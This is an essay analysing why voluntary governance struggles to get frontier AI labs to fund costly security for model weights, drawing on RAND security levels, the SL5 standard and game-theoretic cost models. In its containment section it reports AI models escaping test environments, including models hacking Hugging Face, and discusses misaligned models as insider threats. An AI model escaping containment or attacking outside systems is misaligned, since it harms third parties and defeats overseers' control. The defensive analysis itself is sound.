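# Why private governance struggles to make frontier AI labs pay for costly security

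## What are private governance mechanisms supposed to secure?

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Private governance consists of the rules and pressures that act on a lab without legal compulsion. These are the policies the lab writes for itself and the demands of other companies, industry bodies, standard setters, auditors and insurers. Whether these pressures can make a lab protect its models depends a good deal on what that protection involves and whom it has to keep out.

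### Model weights

A language model produces a reply by converting the user's text into numbers and combining them with billions of other numbers, called model weights. Training sets the weights, which then hold most of what the lab paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024), set out the problem of protecting them, and most later discussion draws on it. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

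A thief who copies the weights therefore skips nearly all of the expense. The thief still needs computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture, meaning how the numbers fit together, but RAND notes that an attacker might work out the architecture from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), points out that a stolen weight file works straight away, whereas stolen research know-how, such as a training method, is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

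The lab also loses control of the copy. It can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts while a model runs on its own servers, but it can't do any of this once a copy is on someone else's machine. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, that whoever holds the weights can also remove the safety training the lab added before release. The lab can't recover the weights either, because anyone who has the file can duplicate it. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing incidents at Meta and the French company Mistral.

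Frontier weights take up terabytes of storage, which helps defenders because moving that much data out unnoticed is harder than moving a document. At one megabyte per second, a single terabyte takes almost twelve days to transfer. But labs can't use the simplest defense, disconnecting the model from all networks, because customers expect it to be online at all hours.

### Who might steal them, and the five Security Levels

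RAND sorted possible attackers into five classes by skill, time and money, and defined a Security Level (SL) for each class as the protection a system needs to withstand attackers in that class.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
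| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion |

SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using modern cloud services sensibly, including multifactor login, access logs, and basic staff training. RAND considers it sufficient against only the most trivial attackers. SL2 adds industry best practice, applied without gaps. The weights stay on servers and off laptops, a key management system holds the encryption keys, and outside reviewers test the defenses. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND ranks them among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

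SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, who have far less money than a crime syndicate but start with legitimate access. For example, in 2024 US federal prosecutors charged a former Google software engineer with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two companies in China, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recounts. At SL3 a lab reduces the number of people who can access the weights and lets them work only through software that makes copying difficult. It also builds two independent layers of defense in case one fails.

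At SL4 the attacker is a state agency, running the kind of operation that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 times a year. Such an agency may hold a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about, so RAND's benchmark does not rely on ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. It requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of security. SL5 requires eight layers, protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret material, and a completely isolated network for all weights except those in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A later RAND study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, describes sites that operators could build today, using proven technology, to run finished models.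 These sites have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

The levels rest on a catalog of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-in. RAND compiled it from published sources and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies. It included a vector if there was evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several testified to uses that are not public. The experts then helped score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with SL1 defenses. RAND generally assigned a protective measure to the lowest level whose attacker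 could plausibly carry out the attack it counters. Eight vectors look infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, which is one reason SL4 differs in kind from what most companies do. A lab also cannot make up for a gap in one category with strength in another, since even excellent encryption does not protect against a bribed engineer.

The security levels rest on structured expert judgment, which is less reliable for the higher levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about the levels above them. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND suspected that it had underestimated the threat, because most of the state operations its interviewees knew about had never become public.

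### Where the labs stand

In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 measures and some still much lower. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3. It notes that Anthropic already has some SL4 controls, such as letting only approved programs run, but that it limits outgoing data through its network, while SL4 calls for a limit in hardware. The Institute for Security and Technology's description of the task force's work, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, considers it likely that on the current path no lab will reach SL5, the top of the scale, before AI systems can automate AI research.

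These placements deserve only moderate confidence. Thiergart stressed that the labs' levels are "not publicly stated anywhere", and neither estimate rests on a published audit. RAND had warned that judging whether a real system meets a given level is difficult and even controversial. Recent incidents also suggest that a lab's security can fall below its nominal level. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. The essay reports that the group used the model, and does not report that it copied the weights, but the incident is still relevant because vetting suppliers is an SL2 measure.

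Another reason for caution is that attackers are changing. RAND described its five classes in terms of people, months and dollars, and scored what was feasible in 2024. The essay reports that the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours, and argues that the newest models may rival some of the most sophisticated human attackers. If so, a $10,000 operation can now achieve more than it could when RAND drew up the scale, and a lab whose defenses stayed the same in effect ranks lower on it.

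### Theft, distillation and containment

Security failures at AI labs involve at least three different problems, though they tend to be reported in the news as one. A measure that works against one problem may do nothing about another.

RAND's scale addresses the theft of weights, in which someone copies the file. The defenses are those already described: giving fewer people access, hardening interfaces, limiting outgoing data, and guarding buildings.

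Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It copies some of the stronger model's ability without access to its weights. The distiller opens accounts and asks questions as a customer would. Lawfare reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to MeriTalk, three US security agencies said in September 2026 that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Checking who customers are, spotting suspicious patterns of queries and capping use all help. RAND counts distillation among its 38 attack vectors, and its SL3 benchmark limits the number of queries per account. But a lab that secures its weights can still have its model's ability copied, because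 it sells the outputs that the distiller collects. How much the lab loses is less clear. Axios quotes the White House official Michael Kratsios arguing that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time.

Containment is the set of technical limits that keep a model inside a closed environment during training or testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. Hugging Face had detected the attack before OpenAI revealed where it came from. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes escapes from internal testing at both labs, which happened without an outsider breaking in. The relevant defenses are cutting the test environment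 off from the internet, restricting what the model can do there and monitoring it closely.

Some defenses serve two purposes. A network with no outside connection, for example, stops a spy from sending weights out and a model from escaping. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, classify a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from its developer's) as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect defenses against states to cover much of this threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it. A lab could thus meet a demanding standard for weight security and still have a serious incident with its own model.

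### Five private mechanisms

A safety framework is a policy in which a lab says which safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Labs began publishing these frameworks in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, counted twelve companies with such a policy, eleven of which cover the security of model weights. The frameworks put a lab's reputation at stake, because critics, staff and customers can hold it to a published promise. Outside scorecards add to this pressure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. The index grades safety broadly, so a higher grade need not mean better security.

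In a joint pledge, several labs make the same promise. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and METR counts four that joined later. The main pressure to comply is again reputational, but here a lab that breaks its word stands out against the others, and each lab can hope its rivals are carrying the same burden.

An industry body is an association funded by the companies it serves. The best-known one for frontier labs is the Frontier Model Forum, whose executive director testified to a US House subcommittee on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). An industry body can in principle exclude a careless company by denying it membership and any information that members share.

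A private standard sets out the requirements in writing, and an outside assessor certifies that a company meets them. Customers put pressure on companies by refusing to buy without the certificate. The SL5 standard of Thiergart and colleagues is an early attempt to write such requirements. Security engineers from frontier labs helped develop it, and it builds on an existing US government catalog of security controls. It is a preliminary draft and does not yet supply the outside assessor, since for buildings it names the company's own chief security officer or site security manager as the accrediting authority.

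An insurer that would have to pay if a model is stolen or escapes can charge a careless lab higher premiums or refuse to cover it. This gives the lab a reason to improve its security only if it wants the cover and the insurer can tell good security from bad.

### Cheap security and costly security

RAND observes that companies have always had a commercial motive to secure their models. Model weights are an expensive asset, so a lab will buy a fair amount of protection without outside pressure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who adapted the five security levels to research know-how, describe the first two as "security hygiene" that places little burden on daily work. The third brings noticeable constraints, and the fourth and fifth are likely to reshape how an organization operates.

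Costly security here means measures that slow research, delay releases or limit how models are sold, beyond what a company would adopt for ordinary business reasons. The boundary between costly and other security doesn't fall exactly between two security levels, since a lab can adopt a single SL4 control with little disruption. The distinction matters because private governance may succeed in spreading less disruptive measures, by publicizing good practice and embarrassing labs that lag behind, and still fail to bring about costly security.

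If the estimates above are right, the typical lab rose from around SL2 to about SL3 between 2025 and 2026, while safety frameworks, a joint pledge and an industry body were all in place. That rise is equally consistent with those mechanisms having worked and with labs protecting a more valuable asset for their own sake. Better evidence would be a case in which a lab gave up research speed, a release date or revenue for security because of private pressure, rather than because of a law, a government or a recent break-in.

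## What does strong security cost a frontier lab?

The SL5 Standard, a March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, is the most detailed account of what a lab would have to build, buy and give up at the top of the security scale. It has 43 controls, or required safeguards, in ten families ranging from access control to supply chains. Nearly every control takes an entry from the US government's catalog, NIST SP 800-53, and adds what an AI lab would have to do differently. The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft, began work in March 2025 and had 100 people in its technical group by early 2026. The draft contains no prices, but for most of its measures it is fairly clear whether a lab would have to spend money, spend time or give up sales.

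### Paying for an option

The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to. It doesn't expect them to run at SL5 today. A lab would therefore pay now for an option it may never use. The task force mainly has in mind a lab switching to SL5 as it approaches full automation of AI research, when rival states would have the strongest reasons to steal or sabotage its models.

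A lab can rewrite its access rules in six months, but it can't put up a shielded building or design a chip in that time, so the first draft covers only measures with long lead times. For example, SL5 requires accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models, to block the host computer from their memory, encrypt what they send one another, and run only approved code. Manufacturers have to build in these features before tapeout, when a finished chip design goes to the factory, so a lab that wants them in 2029 has to negotiate with the manufacturer years earlier and write them into its purchase contracts. Current products don't meet these requirements. Memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depends on the host's processor, and commercial chip makers do not design against physical attack.

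Buildings are also hard to secure after they are built. The walls, floor and ceiling of a secure zone have to form one continuous barrier, with radio shielding designed in from the start as far as possible. Adding the barrier and shielding later would presumably mean taking a working data center out of service.

Before activating the SL5 option, the lab pays for shielded sites, chip features and a pool of vetted staff, and it loses most of that money if it never needs SL5. After activation, it also has to work every day with isolated networks, restricted code and extra approvals. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that creating the option "does not, in and of itself, slow down AI progress". That seems right before activation, provided the lab has money and engineers to spare. But a lab deciding whether to buy the option will also consider the daily burden after activation,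 because the option is worth little if that burden is too great for the lab to use it.

### Buildings, chips and engineers

The standard borrows its building rules from the US intelligence community's requirements for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets. Secure zones have soundproofing, intrusion sensors, filtered power and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that prevent anyone from following someone else in. Racks that run the most sensitive models need a second layer of shielding, which must weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. The task force is unsure whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

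Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report on model weights, estimates in an essay that full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions" in funding. The essay does not explain how Nevo arrived at the figure, how many sites it covers, or how it divides between security and the data center itself. Large AI data centers are expensive with or without shielding, so the figure doesn't show how much SL5 would add to a lab's costs. Nevo also proposes that the government own these facilities, in which case the labs might pay only part of the cost.

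Security also uses computing power that researchers and customers want. A lab can normally link chips in several data centers for a single training run. At SL5, every system that touches a protected model's weights sits inside a "weight enclave", an isolated zone within one building. No network connects the enclaves, so large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted drives. Chips that train a model together need to exchange updates frequently, and they would be mostly idle while the drives are in transit. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across several sites may be infeasible under this rule. They suggest a speculative alternative in which sites exchange updates by drive once a day. Otherwise, a lab with chips spread over three sites would have to train on fewer chips or build one much larger site.

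Other measures take a smaller share of computing capacity. Automated detectors, which have to examine all outside data before a model can use it, also need chips. Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, is available on some current hardware. But *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), notes that nobody has deployed it at the scale of frontier training, where the largest sites will soon contain millions of chips. Until somebody does, a lab can't know how much capacity it would lose.

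Engineers may be scarcer than chips. The engineers who can make a training system run under these restrictions are often the same ones who make it run fast, so any month they spend replacing insecure software is taken from work on the next model. Nevo points out that a leading lab's codebase, which may contain much of this software, can run to billions of lines. Labs also have to design some security measures themselves. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's SL2 to SL4 benchmarks with five existing security standards and found several that none of the standards spelled out, including limits on the rate of output and monitoring of how people and programs interact with the weights.

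### Slower research

A hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave does the most to stop the theft of weights. It works only if the weights are far larger than anything the lab needs to send out. The task force leaves the actual limit to each lab. As a rough illustration, a lab that wants the theft of a one-terabyte model to take at least a year must limit all outgoing traffic to about 32 kilobytes per second. English text takes up roughly 4.5 bytes per token, so the whole enclave could send out about 7,000 tokens per second, which a hundred AI agents writing 70 tokens per second each would use up. A larger model permits a higher limit. Compression would let the lab send more text within the limit, but a thief can compress weights too.

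The standard suggests ways to stay within the bandwidth limit. A lab can remove the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, or send out only combined results. It can also have the strongest model plan an experiment and weaker models outside the enclave run it. Each method saves bandwidth by withholding something a researcher might have wanted, such as the reasoning that would explain why an agent made a mistake.

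Inside the enclave, the lab may run only code that it has tested and cryptographically signed. The standard bans interactive coding, in which a researcher types a few lines, looks at the result and tries again. Many AI researchers work this way. Someone studying a protected model's internal workings would instead have to write the code elsewhere, submit it for testing, wait for a signature, and then receive the results through the narrow channel. If each round takes an hour instead of ten minutes, a researcher gets through eight attempts in a working day instead of 48. Some of the affected work is safety research, because researchers need direct access to a model's weights to find out why it behaves as it does.

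Two people must approve sensitive operations on protected models or their encryption keys. For operations on the weights, at least one of them must be a "custodian", a member of the most heavily vetted group of staff. How much this slows the lab depends almost entirely on how often the rule applies. The delay is trivial for a monthly transfer of weights, but if a lab applied the rule to every fine-tuning run (a short bout of further training), researchers would spend a good part of the week waiting for approval. The lab could appoint more custodians, but that would give spies more people to recruit.

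Cutting the network off from the internet slows people down because datasets, code and documents from outside must all go through a staging area, where software screens them and a person reviews at least some of what it flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no existing detector can reliably catch malicious content from a sophisticated attacker. A lab can make its detectors stricter, but they will then hold up more harmless material.

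Protecting research know-how is harder still. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Governments usually protect such knowledge by compartmentalization, telling people only what they need for their own task. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart warned that the extreme form common in US government programs would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI labs. Researchers who don't know what the next team has tried can't build on what worked and may repeat what failed.

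AI agents worsen this conflict. An agent that writes and runs experiments is most useful when it has free access to code, data and machines. Under the standard, agent-generated experiments run in confined environments with limited privileges, outside the weight enclaves. An agent may have to stop and ask whenever it needs a privilege that the lab has withheld. As agents take over more of a lab's research, a rule that slows them will delay more of its work.

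### Hiring and vetting

The standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. All staff complete a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and for the top two levels the lab also interviews candidates and their references. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and the fifth adds restrictions that continue after a person leaves.

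Only people at the fifth level may enter a secure zone without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be there at all times. A repair that needs only one technician may therefore also occupy two custodians.

These rules lengthen the time between making an offer and getting useful work from the new hire. They also shrink the pool of candidates, since a researcher with several offers may prefer an employer that does not ask about foreign friends. In a talk, Thiergart described the industry as poorly suited to government methods because US clearances take too long, a very large share of technical staff are not US citizens (by an informal estimate from dealing with the companies), and frontier engineers do not want to move to the desert to be near a data center. The 2026 standard addresses the last problem by allowing offices in places such as San Francisco to join the secure network.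 But nobody may bring a wireless device into such an office or hold a video call there, and the office must meet the same building rules, so the lab spends on real estate what it saves on relocation.

Mitch and colleagues also describe legal obstacles to vetting staff. Only US citizens can get a full clearance, and the agency that handles clearances has a substantial backlog. California bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application. The government could run narrower background checks that might cover foreign nationals, but it would need new legal authority and procedures.

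The same RAND team held 17 interviews with people from the federal government, the AI industry and the security community between January and March 2025. It asked about "pain points", meaning the controls that labs find hardest to put in place. The complaints that the report attributes to interviewees are mostly about the government. Interviewees said that official information about threats was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that the number of agencies to deal with was confusing. One industry expert wanted fewer technical details, which companies can often get for themselves, and more of the broad assessments that executives could use. This matters for cost because an executive who can't tell how likely a state attack is will struggle to justify a large budget for stopping one. Few of the interviewees worked at AI labs at the time, so the interviews are weak evidence about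 the daily burden on lab staff. The points about citizenship, backlogs and employment law come from the RAND team's own analysis.

### Late releases and lost sales

A finished model earns nothing from customers until they can use it. If a lab finishes a model before the protection it has decided the model needs, it must either delay the release or release the model underprotected. A missing software control may delay the release by a few weeks, but a missing chip feature could delay it until the next generation of hardware. Even a lab that has paid for the SL5 option may need up to six months to activate it, long enough for a rival to release a better model.

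Activation could then end some sales. The SL5 network has no outside connection, so customers could not use a model running on it over the internet. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab could keep serving models at SL5 at all.

The task force expects that by the time a lab needs SL5, it will earn more by using a frontier model for its own research than by selling access to it. The lab could also keep selling models it considers less dangerous, because it decides which models need SL5 protection. If this forecast is right, isolating a model will cost the lab less in lost sales by the time isolation becomes urgent. But the forecast rests on what lab leaders expect of automated research, and no revenue data supports it yet. A lab that pays for its chips out of sales would find it hard to withdraw its best product from the market.

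Security starts to conflict with a lab's business model well below SL5, for example over where models run. Large customers often want a model on the cloud service they already use, or in their own country, and every location that runs the model needs a copy of the weights. RAND's catalog of attack vectors, which Nevo reproduces, includes less secure copies of sensitive data and suppliers with access to information. Each new site therefore adds a building to guard and an operator to check, but a lab that keeps to a few sites gives up some customers. Politics also favors more sites. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US encourage other countries, apart from rivals such as China, to build their AI systems on American infrastructure.

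OpenAI and Anthropic have softened this conflict by supplying models to US agencies through cloud services that the government has already approved. According to Mitch and colleagues, this lets them serve government clients without applying the full set of security controls to the environments where they develop the models. This keeps the cost down, but the weights originate in environments that those requirements don't cover.

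Selling access also exposes a lab to distillation, and the SL5 Standard includes a protected model's outputs among the assets to defend. Customer checks and strict query limits lose the lab sales, because a software company running thousands of agents may look like a distiller in the logs. Limits loose enough to keep such customers also let a patient distiller with many accounts continue.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of such models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and CNAS finds considerable demand for them. For these developers, protection against theft is worth paying for only until release, although they also have reason to prevent tampering before then. A lab that keeps its weights secret loses customers who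 want to run a model on their own machines. A common rule on weight security would therefore cost some companies far more than others.

Security can also win customers. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often can't judge the risks. But even cautious businesses may not pay for the most expensive measures. They care most about protecting their own data and getting reliable service, and a lab can provide both without being able to stop a foreign intelligence agency from stealing its weights. When a lab uses a model only for its own research, it has no outside customers to demand security.

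Labs do sometimes accept lost sales. CNAS recounts that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release in April 2026 after the model found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws. But the worry was what users might do with the model, not that someone might steal it.

### Could good design keep the cost down?

Nevo's "tens of billions" appears to be the only public figure for the cost of SL5 facilities. There seems to be no public estimate of how much SL4 or SL5 would slow research, delay releases, hamper hiring or reduce sales. Thiergart's "prohibitive" was an informed judgment, and nobody has published a measurement to test it. The more optimistic view that careful design can avoid most of the slowdown could therefore still be right.

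The optimists' case is well supported at the lower security levels. RAND judged in its 2026 study of research know-how that the measures at those levels closely match what most frontier developers may already do. At higher levels, the case depends on confining the strictest rules to a small space. The SL5 Standard bans interactive coding only inside the weight enclaves. In the wider secure network, staff and agents can still try out code that hasn't gone through full human review, as long as it runs in a confined environment. Many engineers never need to handle raw weights and can work with a model by sending it queries. The limit on outgoing data also protects the weights even when other defenses fail, so a lab with a good hardware limit might reasonably relax some of the controls that annoy people most, though the standard itself keeps them.

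Simpler systems may also save money. Thiergart argued that more complex systems give attackers more openings, and that labs should radically simplify how they train models. A simpler system should also be easier to maintain, which might offset some of the cost of simplifying it. Writing about rules that the industry sets for itself, Mitch and colleagues argue that difficult controls don't always give better protection, and that people who know the systems may find cheaper controls that work as well.

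These arguments are fairly persuasive for the theft of weights, which a lab can guard against by securing a few rooms and a narrow channel. They are much weaker for research know-how, which can't be locked in a room, and for researchers who need direct access to the weights. They also do little for a lab that needs to sell its best model over the internet. The task force consulted senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, so its design probably reflects some knowledge of how labs work, but no lab has yet tried to do frontier research under it.

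Nevo proposes small, government-backed pilot facilities that would run finished models but not do their main training. These pilots could produce the first real figures for construction and running costs. They would provide less evidence of how much security slows research unless researchers also tried to do their ordinary work there.

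## Why would a lab underinvest in protecting its own models?

A frontier lab already has a strong reason to protect its models, because it spends heavily to train them and can charge for them only while few other companies have anything as good. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for scrambling how weights are arranged in a chip's memory, argues that for many providers the trained model is the entire product, so a competitor with a stolen copy could wipe out their advantage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a theft could erase years of technological lead. If so, a lab doesn't need a pledge, auditor or insurer to make it protect its models, and any security measure it skips was probably not worth the cost.

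This argument explains fairly well why labs voluntarily adopt the less disruptive measures. It is weaker for costly security, because it assumes that the lab bears most of the damage when someone steals a model.

A lab whose model is stolen still has its own copy and can keep selling access to it. A thief who wants to compete with the lab has to find customers who don't mind where the model came from. A foreign intelligence agency may not want customers, and if it uses the model to find software flaws, the lab's sales may hardly change. The lab's lead also fades whether or not anyone steals the weights. Sytsma (2026) observes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once a lab has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. The lab therefore loses whatever remained of its lead, which may be worth much less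 than it paid for training.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the public may never find out about a hack. The hack could then harm users and national security without directly harming the company's finances or reputation.

If a model is stolen, other people could lose much more than the lab does. As *AI Security Priorities* notes, a thief can strip out the model's safeguards and redistribute it, and a rival country can use it to catch up. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concluded that externalities may lead companies to underinvest in cybersecurity, and called this "rational". A lab can therefore underinvest in protecting its models even if it is careful and judges the threat correctly.

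The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats the same problem as a market failure across AI risks generally. It finds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The harms from stolen weights can be all three. If criminals use a stolen model to break into a hospital a year later, the hospital will probably never learn which lab the model came from, so it won't be able to seek compensation from that lab.

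### How large could the gap be?

Gordon and Loeb published a simple model in 2002 of how much a company should spend on security. The company starts with a probability v of a breach that would cost it L. Spending z lowers the probability, but each further dollar lowers it by less. One convenient formula for the lowered probability is v/(az + 1), where a measures how much protection a dollar buys. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) restates the original assumptions, which include a fixed loss and a fixed level of threat.

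The company wants to minimize its spending plus its expected loss, z + vL/(az + 1). It should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. That gives

z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

or nothing at all if avL is less than 1.

Suppose a lab faces a 40% chance of theft if it spends nothing beyond the basics, and a is 0.02 per $1 million. Suppose also that a theft would cost the lab $2 billion and society, including the lab, $50 billion. These figures are illustrative.

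| Whose loss counts | Loss from a theft | Best spending | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's | $2 billion | $150 million | 10% |
| Everyone's | $50 billion | $950 million | 2% |

The extra $800 million would cut society's expected loss from $5 billion to $1 billion, a very good return. But it would cut the lab's own expected loss by only $160 million, because the lab's chance of losing $2 billion would fall by eight percentage points. A lab that spent the money would be $640 million worse off on average.

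The gap between the best spending for the lab and for society grows if protection is more expensive. If a dollar bought a tenth as much protection, the lab would do best to spend slightly less, about $130 million, and accept a 32% chance of theft. The best spending for society would rise to about $2.7 billion. The highest security levels are probably closer to this case, since each improvement there costs a great deal.

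Whether a lab underinvests depends on how much it would itself lose from a theft, which is the main point in dispute. If a theft would destroy the lab's whole advantage, and that advantage was worth $50 billion, the lab would spend $950 million on security without being asked. No one seems to have published an estimate of what a lab would lose. The argument that labs have enough reason to protect their own models could therefore still hold for a lab whose value rests on one model that nobody else can match. It is less convincing for a lab that expects to replace its model within a year.

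Gordon and Loeb showed that, for the two classes of formula they studied, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss with no spending, whatever the value of a. The lab in the example starts with an expected loss of $800 million, so it should never spend more than about $294 million, however effective the security is.

That limit assumes a fixed threat, but a state can respond to a lab's defenses. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs and benefits. For a broad range of starting vulnerabilities, the Gordon-Loeb formula then gives too low a figure, and a company may reasonably spend up to the full amount it could lose. In the example, this raises the lab's ceiling from $294 million to $2 billion. But a state's effort depends on what the model is worth to it, which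 may have little to do with what the lab would lose. If keeping the state out costs more than $2 billion, the lab is better off not trying, even though society would still want the protection.

The formula also assumes that security improves smoothly with spending, but a half-finished shielded building may add almost no protection against a state attacker. A lab may therefore have to choose between a modest security program and a very large one. If it would reject the very large one, a small increase in its budget won't help much.

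### What changes when a rival is watching?

A lab also has to consider how security affects its position against other labs. Two games show why the kind of pressure on labs matters. In each, two labs simultaneously choose strong or basic security. Each cell lists the lab's own payoff first, then its rival's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

In the head-start game, strong security mainly slows a lab down.

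| Head-start game | Rival chooses strong | Rival chooses basic |
|---|---|---|
| Lab chooses strong | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| Lab chooses basic | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |

If both labs choose strong security, neither loses ground and thieves get less, so each receives 7. But if its rival chooses strong security, a lab can get 9 by choosing basic security and releasing its models sooner. If its rival chooses basic security, a lab gets 6 with basic security and only 3 with strong. Basic security is therefore the dominant choice, meaning it is best whatever the rival does. Both labs end up with 6 although both would prefer 7, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

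Promises between labs don't solve the problem, because a lab still gains 2 by breaking its promise of strong security even when it is certain its rival will keep the same promise. A sanction can solve it, such as a fine or the loss of something the lab values. A penalty above 2 for basic security makes it unprofitable to cheat on a strong rival, so two strong labs will stay strong. A penalty above 3 makes strong security the better choice whatever the rival does.

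When the penalty is between 2 and 3, it is stable for both labs to choose strong security or for both to choose basic. With a penalty of 2.5, a lab facing a rival with basic security gets 3.5 from basic security and only 3 from strong, so neither lab gains by switching alone. A lab should then choose strong security only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. With a weaker penalty of 2.1, it would have to be more than 90% sure.

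The shared-harm game changes one pair of payoffs. A theft from either lab now hurts both, and a lab that is the only easy target attracts all the thieves. That lab's head start is no longer worth the damage, so its payoff falls from 9 to 5.

| Shared-harm game | Rival chooses strong | Rival chooses basic |
|---|---|---|
| Lab chooses strong | 7, 7 | 3, 5 |
| Lab chooses basic | 5, 3 | 6, 6 |

A lab that knows its rival has strong security now prefers strong security too, even without the threat of punishment, because its payoff is 7 rather than 5. But if it expects its rival to have basic security, it still prefers basic, because strong security would slow it down without preventing the theft that hurts both. With these payoffs, a lab should choose strong security if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above 60%. The labs need a way to verify each other's security, and a shared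 audit might be enough.

Even a very large disaster may not be enough to put the labs in the shared-harm game. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which all the players suffer the same catastrophe. Because the catastrophe harms a player equally whether it or its rival moves first, it cancels out when the player compares the two outcomes. The players then race as if the risk were absent, however large it is.

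If a lab expects spies to get a similar model from a rival anyway, protecting its own model won't prevent the shared harm from theft, so that harm gives it no reason to invest in security. Once the rival is secure, the lab's own choice decides whether spies get a model at all, and the shared harm becomes a reason to invest. The lab's decision therefore depends on how much of the harm it can prevent, which depends on how secure the other labs are.

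### Which game are the labs playing?

In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) studied this kind of dependence using the example of airline baggage. An airline can pay to screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it doesn't have time to screen bags from other airlines before a connecting flight. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 arrived this way, in a bag from Malta that airports in Frankfurt and London did not inspect.

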